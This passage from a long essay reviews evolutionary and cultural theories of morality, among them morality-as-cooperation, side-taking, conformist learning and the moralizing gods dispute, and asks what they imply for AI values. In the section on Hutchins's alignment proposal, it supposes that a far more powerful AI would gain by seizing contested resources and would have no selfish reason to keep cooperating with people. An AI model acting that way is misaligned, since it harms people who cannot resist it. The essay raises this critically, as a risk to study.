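|---|---|---|
| Relatives carry the same genes | Help them when Hamilton's rule favours it | Caring for family, avoiding incest |
| People gain only if they act together | Conventions, leaders, badges of membership | Loyalty to the group, following local custom |
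| A partner can take a favour and give nothing back | Conditional cooperation | Returning favours, making amends, taking revenge |
| A fight would hurt both rivals | The stronger displays strength | Bravery |
| A fight would hurt both rivals | The weaker gives way | Respect for superiors |
| Rivals want something they can divide | Split it according to bargaining power | Fairness, compromise |
| Rivals want something that one already holds | The newcomer gives way | Respect for property |

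This account counts bravery and deference as forms of cooperation because rivals do better if they can find out who would win without fighting. Red deer stags roar at each other before any fight, and a stag that cannot keep up usually leaves. Together, the display and the retreat spare both stags injury.

Respect for property is the easiest of the seven to work through. Suppose two foragers keep meeting at fruit trees, and one of them always got there first. The fruit is worth 6 and an injury costs 10. If both fight, each has an even chance of getting the fruit or the injury, so a fight is worth (6 − 10)/2 = −2 on average. If neither is willing to fight, they share and get 3 each. Now suppose that nearly everyone fights for a tree they reached first and leaves a tree that somebody else reached first. A woman who arrives first half the time can expect the following from meeting such people:

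| Her policy | When she is first | When she is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect possession | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Always fight | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Never fight | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Once respecting possession is common, an individual does best by following the rule too, so selection or self-interest will keep it in place. This holds only while the harm from an injury outweighs the value of the fruit. If the fruit were worth 12, always fighting would yield 6.5 and respecting possession 6, so the rule would break down.

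The opposite rule, that whoever came first must give way, passes the same test with the same numbers. In practice, though, the newcomer then becomes the holder and has to give way to the next arrival, so nobody keeps a tree long enough to eat. The game explains why people would settle on some convention, but explaining why they settle on possession requires further facts, such as how long someone must keep a tree to eat from it.

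The number seven is also less fundamental than it looks. Curry's doctoral thesis, *Morality as Natural History*, listed four main types of cooperation, including conflict resolution. The later version splits conflict resolution into bravery, deference, division and possession, and Curry and his co-authors expect more types to come from game theory.

### What would refute the theory

The theory predicts that no society will regard any of the seven behaviours as morally bad. A society that condemned returning favours, or a large area of morality unrelated to cooperation, would count against it. The theory also predicts that care and purity, two of Haidt's foundations, are not separate kinds of morality, because neither matches a particular type of cooperation.

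Curry and colleagues allow, however, that people may condemn a cooperative act if it obstructs a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. People may also praise an uncooperative act, such as disobeying a boss to report a crime. Both examples are sensible, but the theory provides no way to decide which form of cooperation is larger. If a society condemned loyalty, someone could probably find a larger form of cooperation that the loyalty obstructed, so the case would not clearly count against the theory.

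### The test in 60 societies

Curry and colleagues tested the prediction with the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of anthropologists' writings on hundreds of societies. They used a sample of 60 societies that the archive's compilers had drawn at random within six world regions, partly to limit the number that had inherited or copied their customs from one another. For each society, the archive has at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had spent more than a year there and knew the language. Curry and colleagues took every paragraph indexed under ethics or norms and found more by searching for words such as "betray", "coward" and "thief". This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest from 1704.

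Curry and Mullins each read all the paragraphs and recorded whether any of the seven behaviours appeared as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had judged relevant. Agreement between the two sets of codes was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for dividing disputed resources. The coders then resolved all their differences through discussion. They had often disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a relevant judgement, but never about whether a judgement was positive or negative.

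Of the 962 judgements in the final count, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated by others. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk approved of respecting property. Curry and colleagues interpret the exception as one form of cooperation, the display of dominance, outweighing another.

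Respect for property appeared in 54 of the 60 societies and fairness in only 9. The average society had between four and five of the seven. The Taiwan Hokkien had all seven, while the Somali and the Khasi of India had one each. The Somali result is poor evidence of a narrow morality, because societies with more text in the archive tended to have more of the seven.

The figure for fairness is low partly because, under the coding rules, a paragraph counted only if dividing something had settled or prevented a dispute. The third coder marked another 148 cases, mostly of generous sharing, but the other two left them out because they often could not tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or anyone at all. Although the ethnographers recorded plenty of praise for sharing, a designer cannot cite this study as evidence of a universal standard of equal shares.

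A more serious limitation is that the coders looked for only seven cooperative behaviours. They found at least one of these in 761 (22%) of the 3,460 paragraphs. Many of the other paragraphs may have expressed no moral judgement, but Curry and colleagues mention finding rules about laziness, honesty, chastity, gossip, purity and what gods and ancestors expect, which the coding scheme did not cover. So the study is good evidence that people in many societies approve of cooperation, but it could not have shown that all of their morality is about cooperation.

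The coding instructions also made positive results easy to get. A bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and "loyalty", "bravery" and "respect" are words of praise in English. An ethnographer describing a people who despised fighters would probably write about aggression instead of bravery, so the coders might have found no condemnation of bravery to record.

### The commentators and the reply

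The journal printed four comments with the paper. The economist Herbert Gintis welcomed it as support for his own work on the origins of human politics. The psychologist Paul Bloom praised the data but thought morality plainly extends beyond cooperation. He noted that people everywhere care how others treat the dead and are outraged by a man who has sex with a pig, and he found it hard to believe that they object to the man because he is a bad cooperator. Bloom also pointed out that anyone who punches a stranger will be in trouble in any community, and suggested that such attacks might be closer to the core of morality than bravery or property.

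Curry and colleagues replied that the wrongness of harm depends on its effect on cooperation. In their view, an unprovoked punch is wrong, punishment and self-defence are good, and harm in a purely competitive setting is neutral, because "all's fair in love and war". They also suggested an explanation for sexual morality from each of the seven domains. For example, they treated marriage as teamwork, infidelity as a broken exchange, monogamy as an equal division of partners, and pursuing somebody else's partner as similar to theft.

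With seven domains available, almost any rule will fit at least one. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, two other commentators, had raised the Indian ban on killing cows, which they said causes hunger without regulating how people treat one another. The reply was that people may regard cows as family, as a mark of group identity, as deserving gratitude or as a sign of wealth. These four explanations of one taboo were all produced after the fact, which is the habit Gould and Lewontin complained about. The reply presents such ideas as hypotheses for future research, and some could fail. For example, if people favour monogamy because it shares out partners, they should condemn polygamy most where it leaves many men without wives.

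Bloom also asked why people think cooperation is right, rather than simply liking it as they like ice cream. Rats and dogs cooperate too, presumably without any idea of duty. Curry and colleagues answered that other people impose the demands of cooperation on us, and that some acts promote cooperation whether we like it or not, so moral demands feel external. This explains why people would want others to feel bound by a rule, but it less clearly explains why people feel bound themselves.

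The philosopher David Wong raised the problem of conflicts between values. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness over his father. Family loyalty and respect for property are both on the list, so the list does not determine what the son should do. The coders could not measure how societies ranked the seven values, but they had the impression that family came before group in some places and after it in others. An AI assistant would need such a ranking to advise the son.

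### A dictionary for 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the survey to 256 societies, including the original 60. They listed words for virtues and vices in each of the seven domains, such as "clan" and "deadbeat dad" for family, and asked colleagues for more. They then used a lexical database to find related words, and two of the three researchers removed mistakes, such as "member" in the sense of the male organ. A program then calculated the percentage of words in each of 9,653 paragraphs on ethics that came from each list.

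To validate the dictionary, Alfano and colleagues checked whether these percentages could predict the earlier hand coding of 2,436 paragraphs. Each word list was the best predictor of its own domain, and the predictions were right about 80% of the time. That figure overstates the dictionary's performance because the values were often absent. Human coders had found family values in only 138 paragraphs, so a program that labeled every paragraph "no" would have been right 94% of the time. The dictionary program flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, of which 110 were correct. On the agreement scale from 0 to 1, the dictionary scored between 0.08 for fairness and 0.25 for family.

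The errors add up when the unit is a whole society, because one false alarm is enough to credit a society with a value:

| Domain | 60 societies, by hand | Same 60, by program | 196 others, by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
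| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The program's figures for bravery also include generosity. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program overestimates by roughly the same amount everywhere, so the seven values must be about as common in the 196 new societies as in the original 60. But the program's figures for the new societies are lower in every row, by 7 to 19 percentage points.

The dictionary also does not distinguish approval from disapproval, so "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. The larger study therefore adds little to the finding that 961 of 962 judgements were positive, and its most informative part may be the passages the researchers checked manually.

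Several of those passages describe people who admired theft. The Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle. Greek villagers respected the skill of an animal thief who got away with it, even when he had stolen from them. Among the Pashtun, adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other. Raids on enemies are not a major problem for the theory, because the coding rules for property covered only theft from one's own group. The Pashtun children are harder to explain this way.

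Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as bravery competing with property, which fits the descriptions well but not what they found about the !Kung San of southern Africa. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of brave masculinity and admire healers instead. Curry and colleagues had reported that none of their 60 societies, which did not include the !Kung, showed explicit indifference to any of the seven behaviours. The !Kung seem indifferent to at least the warlike kind of bravery. Similarly, one ethnographer reported that the Navajo have no moral obligation to return help, although another had reported that they expect people to repay every debt.

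Researchers can avoid fixing the categories beforehand by asking people what they consider moral. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues did this at eight field sites with free-listing, in which people name whatever comes to mind when asked what makes someone good or bad. They looked for ideas shared across sites and ideas found at only one, then examined whether people's moral ideas were related to their behavior in an experimental game. Eight sites are far fewer than 256 societies, but the answers come directly from the people being studied, who can name laziness or impiety if that is what they think of first. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* takes a similar approach to old texts. It questions whether existing theories cover all the moral concerns of non-Western societies, so it starts from traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment.

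### What universality can show

If people everywhere do approve of all seven behaviours, their approval may be an adaptation, but people can also reach the same answer separately because they face the same problem. Everyone who stores grain keeps it dry, and they don't need a specific instinct to do so. The fruit-tree example works equally well whether the foragers inherited their respect for possession or learned it from fighting.

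Morality-as-cooperation is neutral between these explanations. Curry and colleagues define morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions, and Alfano and colleagues add that innate feelings, inherited norms and invented institutions could all solve the same problems of cooperation. The surveys therefore cannot show that any of the seven values is an adaptation, even if the theory is correct. A third possibility is that the values look universal because researchers searched for them and had no category for others. The coding explains much of why cooperation seems to make up the whole of morality, but much less of why negative judgements were nearly absent, since the coders were also looking for those.

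Evidence about how moral values vary would be more useful. The theory predicts that people will value a type of cooperation more where it brings greater benefits, so reciprocity should matter most to those who trade with strangers, and bravery to those who are often at war. Neither survey tested this. Even if the prediction held, it would be unclear whether people had learned which kinds of cooperation benefit them or had inherited a disposition that responds to circumstances.

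Two of the seven values, group loyalty and deference to superiors, should make a designer hesitate. In the coding guide, loyalty included favoring one's own group and going to war for it, deference included obeying those higher in a hierarchy, and reciprocity, another of the seven, included revenge. Developers may well want an AI system to defer to the people responsible for it when they correct it. They would not want a general respect for rank that made it reluctant to help a nurse report a dangerous surgeon. Loyalty is worse because somebody has to choose the group, and an assistant loyal to its maker or to one country would be a threat to everybody else.

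The list also omits honesty, which designers need in an AI system. Curry and colleagues name it among the moral phenomena that the theory has yet to explain, so a system trained only on the seven values would have no separate rule against lying.

### Choosing sides in a quarrel

Some evolutionary psychologists think moral condemnation evolved for a purpose other than cooperation. In *Mysteries of morality* (2009), Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban argued that existing theories left three facts unexplained. People judge disputes that don't involve them, they want wrongdoers punished, and they claim to apply the same rules to everyone, including their friends. Theories of cooperation explain why people are kind to relatives and partners, but they imply that people would also favour them when judging disputes.

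In 2013 DeScioli and Kurzban proposed that condemnation helps bystanders choose the same side. Suppose the woman with the leaking roof and her neighbour come to blows, ten villagers have to back one or the other, and each villager suffers harm equal to the number on the opposite side. If the village splits five against five, each villager suffers 5 units of harm, for a total of 50. If all ten back the same person, none of them is hurt.

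The villagers could all side with the stronger party, but then he would win every quarrel and could soon do as he liked. If each sided with a friend, the village would often split evenly. They could instead all side against whoever broke a rule that everyone knows. The neighbour promised to come and didn't, so all ten can back the woman without conferring, though the rules may favour him next time. This works as long as everyone can see who broke the rule, even if the rule benefits nobody.

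This would explain why people defend rules that do harm. Besides the ban on killing cows, Smith and Kurzban gave the example of the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents deals that would help both buyer and seller. They also cited an experiment in which people said they would be more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. If moral judgement served to help kin, people should also have judged killing the sibling less wrong, but they judged the two acts equally wrong.

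DeScioli and colleagues ran another experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other and then chose between an equal split of the earnings and a proportional one. The player who did more work thought the proportional split was fairer, while the other thought the equal split was. This fits the idea that people promote whichever rule will bring others to their side, though almost any theory allows for some self-serving bias.

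Curry and colleagues accept most of these facts but deny that they count against the cooperation theory. They argue that we should expect strategies for cooperating to be self-serving, because selection favours those who do well out of them. They also expect these strategies to be rules instead of calculations about consequences, and to work badly on new problems such as organ transplants. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves the theory compatible with both rules that help everyone and rules that help no one.

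The side-taking account has the opposite difficulty of explaining why so many societies have settled on the same rules if any well-known rule will do. DeScioli and Kurzban can reply that people campaign for rules that suit them, and that nearly everyone has relatives and possessions to protect. But then both theories predict much the same rules. A better test would be whether people condemn others more readily when a quarrel threatens to divide their community. The side-taking account predicts that they do, while the theory based on seven types of cooperation gives little reason to expect it.

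An AI assistant that millions of people consult about their quarrels would give all the bystanders the same signal about which side to take. If DeScioli and Kurzban are right that condemnation evolved to provide such a signal, whoever decided what the assistant condemns would have considerable power over who wins.

### An alignment proposal based on cooperation

*Morality as Cooperation Part II* (Hutchins, 2024), the middle part of a long essay on the forum LessWrong, bases an approach to AI alignment on Curry's theory. Hutchins assumes that people will not be able to fully control an AI more intelligent than they are, and looks for a stable way for the two to cooperate. According to Hutchins, if cooperation brings tangible benefits, intelligent agents will be forced to work out a protocol for it, and universal moral values should follow by logic that any rational agent could accept. The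 essay also proposes experiments in which simple AI agents develop moral rules, which researchers could then check for faults and improve.

This could go wrong when one party is much more powerful than the other. In the fruit tree example, respect for possession was stable because a fight was equally dangerous for both foragers. An AI that won every fight unharmed would get 6 by always fighting, whether it came first or second, and an average of only 3 by respecting possession. Exchange has a similar weakness, because a partner has no selfish reason to keep returning favours to people who have nothing it wants. Experiments with evenly matched agents would miss both problems, so researchers would need to make some agents much stronger than the rest and test whether the rules that protect the weak survive.

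Hutchins recognises that a morality of this kind protects only members of the group, and hopes that people and AI systems can come to include one another, as people have gradually included foreigners and some animals. Hutchins attributes part of that widening to trade, which gave people reasons to cooperate with strangers in distant countries. An AI that could do everything for itself would not have those reasons, so its designers would have to give it a concern for people that did not depend on what they could offer it.

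## Cultural evolution of moral norms

In Ding county, a rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and close to zero by 1919, according to the political scientist Gerry Mackie. Genes cannot change a population that fast. The theory of cultural evolution explains such changes by how people choose whom to learn from. It also explains how a painful custom could last for centuries, which is worth understanding before building an AI system to learn human norms.

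### Copying the successful and copying the majority

Nobody has time to test every rule of conduct, so people copy others, and it makes sense to copy those who are doing well. A young farmer who imitates the richest man in the village will probably pick up some useful techniques. But he can't tell which habits made the man rich, so he may also copy how the man prays and treats his wife. A norm can spread this way without benefiting anyone who adopts it.

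Another policy is to copy the majority. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson published the standard model in 1985. Suppose that a fraction p of adults follow a norm, and that each child observes three random adults. If two of the three follow the norm, a child who copies one of them at random will adopt it with probability 2/3. If only one follows it, the probability is 1/3. A conformist child exaggerates the majority, so the probabilities become 2/3 + D/3 and 1/3 − D/3, where D measures the strength of conformity from 0 to 1. Adding up all the possible trios gives the fraction of the next generation who follow the norm:

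new p = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

If 60% of adults follow the norm and D is 0.3, this comes to

0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.6144.

Although the norm gains only 1.4 percentage points in the first round of learning, about 83% of people follow it after ten rounds. A norm that starts at 40% loses 1.4 points in the first round and keeps declining.

Experimenters disagree about how often people copy the majority disproportionately. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas found no such bias in 2009, but Thomas Morgan and colleagues found one in 2012. If people do have this bias, a plausible reason is that it keeps them safe, since a newcomer who eats what everyone else eats is unlikely to be poisoned. But no term in the equation depends on whether the norm is good.

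The two kinds of copying can pull in opposite directions. If s is the advantage that people see in following the norm, a simple combined model is

change in p = p(1 − p) × [D(2p − 1) + s].

With D at 0.3, a norm that 40% of people follow will spread if s is above 0.06, but a norm that 1% follow needs an s of more than 0.29. A better norm can therefore die out just because few people follow it yet. In Ding county, s was also negative for a family that stopped binding feet on its own, because it could expect trouble finding a husband for its daughter. Reformers in China got round this by founding societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so the new norm was in the majority within each society from the start.

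Punishment can also hold a norm in place. If following a norm leaves people 5 units worse off, but their neighbours' punishment for breaking it leaves them 8 units worse off, they will follow it whatever it requires. Boyd and Richerson made this point in the title of their 1992 paper, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

### Competition between groups

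If groups can get stuck with different norms, competition between groups may decide which norms last. A group whose members share food in a famine or fight bravely may grow, conquer its neighbours, or attract migrants and imitators. This process is called cultural group selection. Its supporters use it to explain why people cooperate with large numbers of strangers, which is hard to explain by kin selection or reciprocity.

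Biologists have long been suspicious of group selection, and an example with genes instead of norms shows why. Two villages have 100 people each. Without communal work, everyone would have 2 children. Helping with the work reduces the helper's own number of children by 1, but its benefits add 3 children, spread evenly over the village.

| | Helpers at first | Children per helper | Children per shirker | Helpers in next generation |
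|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village A | 80% | 3.4 | 4.4 | 76% |
| Village B | 20% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 13% |
| Both together | 50% | | | 51% |

Shirkers do better in each village, but helpers increase overall because the village with more helpers grows faster. This depends on the villages staying different. If the children mix completely before having their own, the share of helpers falls to about 42% in the following generation. Human groups intermarry a lot, so most biologists think genetic selection between them has been weak.

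Migration may erode differences in norms less than genetic differences, because migrants keep their genes but often adopt local customs. In 2009, Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries and estimated that about 8% of the variation in cultural values lay between countries, versus about 0.5% of genetic variation. Norms can still spread slowly through competition between groups. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups broke up or died out, and concluded that a beneficial norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Foot-binding disappeared from Ding county much faster, so competition between groups cannot be the main explanation there.

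Steven Pinker argued in 2012 that calling competition between groups "selection" adds nothing to ordinary history, because groups do not copy themselves as genes do and leaders often design institutions deliberately. Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton argued in 2016 that the evidence offered for cultural group selection, such as large differences between groups, fits theories based on individual advantage just as well. They have a point, because showing that groups differ does not show that competition made them cooperative. It is very plausible that some norms help groups expand, but nobody has established how much of human cooperation this explains. The dispute matters little to someone designing an AI's values, because the norms that help a group win may include enslaving prisoners.

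### A built-in readiness to learn norms

Genes could still have shaped how people learn norms. Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich argued in 2011 that once ancestral groups had rules and punished those who broke them, anyone slow to learn the rules suffered for it. Selection would then have favoured what they call a norm psychology, a readiness to look for local rules, follow them and get angry at people who break them. On this view, culture created the conditions for the genetic change and supplies most of the rules.

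In 2006, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich described how such a psychology might work. In their model, one mechanism detects behaviour that suggests a norm, infers the rule and stores it. Another produces the motives to obey stored rules and to punish violators. In this model, people are motivated to follow a rule for its own sake, so someone may tip a waiter in a city she will never visit again. In an experiment by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008), two- and three-year-olds learned an invented game and then saw a puppet play it differently. Many of the three-year-olds protested that this was wrong, though the rule was arbitrary and the puppet had harmed nobody.

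This view conflicts with Mikhail's theory of innate moral grammar if the theory means that children are born with most moral rules. The wide range of ultimatum game offers across small societies is easier to explain if people learn what a fair share is. But children need some capacity for learning norms, and that capacity may make certain norms easier to learn. Nichols tested this in 2002 with a manual of manners that Erasmus wrote for boys in 1530. Rules against disgusting acts, such as those involving spit or mucus, were more likely than the other rules to have survived into modern manners. An innate aversion can therefore influence which norms last even if no norm is innate.

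A second form of nativism is harder to distinguish from cultural learning. Cosmides and Tooby have argued that the same inborn mechanism can produce different behaviour in different surroundings, just as identical jukeboxes in London and Rio could play different songs if each responded to its location. Variation between societies is therefore not evidence against this view. Better evidence comes from comparing people who share surroundings but have different cultural backgrounds, or from experiments that change only the norm.

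### Children in eight societies

In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) tested 255 adults and 833 children aged 4 to 17 in eight societies, ranging from Berlin and Phoenix to the Shuar of Ecuador and the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania. Each person chose between keeping two rewards and keeping one while giving the other to an absent, anonymous peer. Before choosing, they watched a video of a local adult thinking about the same choice. The adult said either that sharing was right and keeping both was wrong, that keeping both was right and sharing was wrong, or that both were OK.

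Adults saw only the neutral video. About 54% of the Americans shared, compared with 20% of the Shuar and 20% of the Hadza. In seven of the societies, House and colleagues then asked adults whether the generous or the selfish message was more correct. People's own answers predicted whether they had shared, and so did the answers of others in their society. Children who saw the neutral video began to make choices similar to those of local adults at about eight to ten years old.

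In the six societies where children saw the other two videos, the generous message multiplied the odds of sharing by about 4.3, and the selfish one cut them to a little over a third. A child with a 30% chance of sharing after the neutral video would have a chance of about 65% after the generous message and 14% after the selfish one. Both effects appeared in all six societies, and allowing the pattern of development to differ between societies did not improve the statistical model. In a companion study of 603 children in six societies, *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), children began to punish on behalf of others in middle childhood, again at similar ages across societies.

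The experiment shows clearly that a few words can change how children share, but less clearly that the children were responding to a norm. They had just heard an adult call one choice wrong, and before choosing they had to repeat to the experimenter which option was right. House and colleagues acknowledge that the younger children in Berlin and Phoenix may simply have done what adults seemed to want. The fieldworkers also knew the hypotheses. The evidence that responsiveness grows with age is modest, because the age effect was borderline for the generous message and absent for the selfish one. Adults were asked about correctness after they chose, so some may have given answers that justified their choice.

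Even if children everywhere become ready to follow norms, they might learn this readiness because adults everywhere correct them. The results are better evidence that culture supplies much of the content of norms than that natural selection built a special mechanism for absorbing it.

### WEIRD samples and the medieval Church

Most psychologists would never have noticed these differences, because they mainly tested people like the Americans. In 2010 Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan gave such populations the name WEIRD, the acronym in the title of the paper that introduced the revised moral foundations questionnaire. They cited an estimate that 96% of participants in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries with 12% of the world's population. They also showed that these participants were often unusual by world standards, so a finding about them may not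 be a finding about human nature. The paper had more than 5,000 citations by 2019, according to Harvard Magazine's *Can the Catholic Church Help Explain Western Psychology?*

In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019), Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues tried to explain how Westerners became psychologically unusual. In most farming societies, people lived among clans and often married cousins, which rewarded loyalty and obedience within the family. From about 500 CE, the Western Church gradually banned marriages between cousins, at one point out to sixth cousins. It also banned polygamy and adoption, and encouraged couples to set up their own homes. Schulz and colleagues argue that people who had to deal with strangers instead of cousins became more individualistic, less conformist and fairer to outsiders.

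They tested this with 24 measures. In one with obvious moral content, people say whether they would lie in court to protect a friend whose reckless driving has killed a pedestrian. Across countries, the number of centuries under the Western Church correlated at 0.63 with a combined scale of individualism and fairness to strangers. The correlation was much weaker for the Eastern Church, which never adopted such broad bans on cousin marriage.

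Countries differ in many ways, so comparisons within them are more persuasive. Across 92 Italian provinces, doubling the rate of cousin marriage was associated with about 8 fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, against an average of 28. Schulz and colleagues also compared adults born in the same European country to immigrant mothers. Those whose mothers came from places with a longer history under the Western Church were more individualistic and trusting, by 16% to 29% of a standard deviation for every extra thousand years. These people grew up under the same government and in the same economy, so the differences are hard to explain by present surroundings alone.

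Schulz and colleagues admit that without a natural experiment they cannot firmly establish the cause. The Church's rules may have taken hold most easily where families were already small and independent. One of the measures, the importance people attach to behaving properly, showed no relationship, and within Europe the link between cousin marriage and individualism was not statistically significant. Parents pass on genes as well as customs, though Schulz and colleagues think that differences within countries, tied to fairly recent history, point mainly to culture. The study is good evidence that family institutions and attitudes to strangers are linked and that families hand down some of the difference, but it is weaker evidence that the medieval Church started it.

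### The moralizing gods retraction

Tests of theories against the whole of history depend heavily on how researchers coded the records, as a dispute about religion showed. Norenzayan and others had proposed the Big Gods hypothesis, that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing made strangers more trustworthy and so helped societies grow. In 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that growth came first, and that moralizing gods seemed to appear only after a society had reached about a million people. They used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information, with data for this study from 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*.

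Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, examined the data and code. Of the 801 observations in the analysis, 490 (61%) recorded the presence of moralizing gods as unknown. The code had turned all of these into absences, which the original paper did not mention. Most of the unknowns came from smaller societies, which often had no writing. Hawaiians, for example, probably believed in spirits that punished wrongdoing long before Europeans arrived, but the dataset first records such gods when Europeans came and wrote about them. Of the 12 regions that mattered most, only one had a known absence before the first known presence.

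When Beheim and colleagues used only the known cases, they found the reverse, with moralizing gods appearing before the growth in complexity. Moving each first appearance back by a century was also enough to reverse the result. Patrick Savage, one of the original team, replied in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the critics had mishandled regions where conquest or contact brought in the new gods. Both sides had a stake in the result, since Norenzayan and Henrich were among the critics.

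Beheim's team posted its criticism in May 2019, and *Nature* accepted it about 21 months later, according to Retraction Watch (2021). Whitehouse and colleagues then retracted the paper. They agreed that they should have labelled the earlier periods as absent or "inferred absent" in the dataset itself, but maintained that their conclusions still had strong support. Their corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reports much the same findings.

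In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) now attribute both large societies and moralizing religion to warfare and productive farming, not to each other. Benjamin Purzycki and other critics still dispute how the team coded its historical data. Turchin and colleagues reply that the critics overlooked 210 pages of notes justifying the coding. An earlier study of Austronesian societies found that belief in supernatural punishment in general tended to come before political complexity, while belief in supreme moralizing gods came after it, as reported in Scientific American's *Complex Societies Evolved without Belief in All-Powerful Deity*.

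To the field's credit, the data were open, and outsiders found the problem within weeks. But the journal's reviewers had let through a paper whose main result depended on an unstated assumption about most of its data, and correcting the record took two years. The order of events is still uncertain. A designer should put little weight on any claim about the moral effects of institutions over thousands of years until critics have had time to examine how the data were coded. The Church study deserves somewhat more trust, mainly because it also has evidence from living people within single countries.

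### Fitting an AI system to local norms

If most moral content is local and learned, designers may be wrong to look for one set of human values. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues develop this idea in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They note that people act differently with friends, with family and at the office, and that a system for writing comedy should likewise behave differently from one that handles customer complaints. In their theory, people mostly decide what to do by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this, and they answer by completing the pattern from experience. Communities maintain these patterns by approving of some behaviour and disapproving of the rest. On this theory, then, an AI system should behave appropriately for its setting.

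In a 2025 paper on the theory's political implications, Leibo and others doubt that people would agree on values even with unlimited time to discuss them, so they want communities to be able to adapt AI systems to their own norms and keep revising them. This fits the evidence from House and colleagues better than a universal list does. A school in Pune and a company in Berlin, for example, could reasonably want different assistants. But the theory mainly explains how people live together despite disagreeing, and it is less helpful when a community agrees on something terrible.

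Norms also change after an AI has been trained. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which cites Boyd and Richerson on conformity and prestige, models what happens if everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values. The model represents each person's values as a point in space, and the values that would best suit current conditions as another point, which drifts. People move towards that second point as they learn from experience, but the assistant pulls them back because it keeps a record of what they used to value.

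If the drift is steady, each person ends up behind it by

lag = v(a + m) ÷ (m × l),

where v is the speed of the drift, a is the assistant's influence, m is how fast its memory updates and l is how fast the person learns. With the default values in the paper (0.002, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), the lag is 0.08. Without any influence from the assistant it would be 0.04, so the assistant doubles it. Raising m to 0.5 brings the lag down to 0.048. People in the model don't notice the problem, because they judge the assistant by whether it agrees with them, and it does.

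Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. They suggest weakening the assistant's influence whenever a person's values fall behind and letting its memory update faster. They also show that strong social influence can draw two groups with different needs towards a compromise that suits neither. People in their model move towards the average of their neighbours, so the model leaves out conformist bias, which would tend to wipe out the smaller group's norm.

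These results follow largely from the model's assumptions. If assistants pull people towards the past and the future is better by definition, assistants do harm. Some experiments show that language models can shift people's opinions, but nobody has measured a pull towards a person's own earlier values like the one in the model. The model is useful because it makes its assumptions explicit, including the most questionable one, that the future is better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an assistant that favours old values might protect people in such cases.

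### Keeping out a bad norm

Suppose a mother in Ding county in 1889 had asked an AI assistant that had learned local norms whether to bind her daughter's feet. It would have told her to, because 99% of families did. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the best values are those that suit current conditions, so any reluctance she felt would count as a failure to adapt, and an assistant that remembered it would hold her back. Reformers ended the custom by rejecting a norm that nearly everyone around them accepted.

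Nothing in the learning process itself would stop an AI system from absorbing a bad norm. Conformity favours common norms, punishment can sustain almost any norm, and competition between groups favours norms that help a group win. A system that advises millions of people could make this worse by repeating the majority's view to the minority, which in effect raises D, the strength of conformity.

Designers can remove one source of error by teaching a system to distinguish people's private views from their public behaviour. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. Men who learned the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. A system that learned only from public behaviour would have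 helped preserve a norm that most of these men did not want. But asking people privately would not have been enough in Ding county if most parents sincerely thought footbinding was best for their daughters.

A norm-learning system therefore needs some limits that it does not learn from the community it serves, and cultural evolution cannot supply them. The research does justify letting a system learn local norms for matters such as how to greet an elder, how bluntly to refuse a request or what to say to a mourner, where norms vary widely and a mistake is usually easy to correct. It also justifies distrusting any "human" standard based only on WEIRD samples. A designer should be much slower to let a system adopt a norm that harms people who can neither object to it nor leave, such as foot-binding, which in Ding county often began when girls were about six.

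## Whether an evolved value is for that reason a value to give an AI

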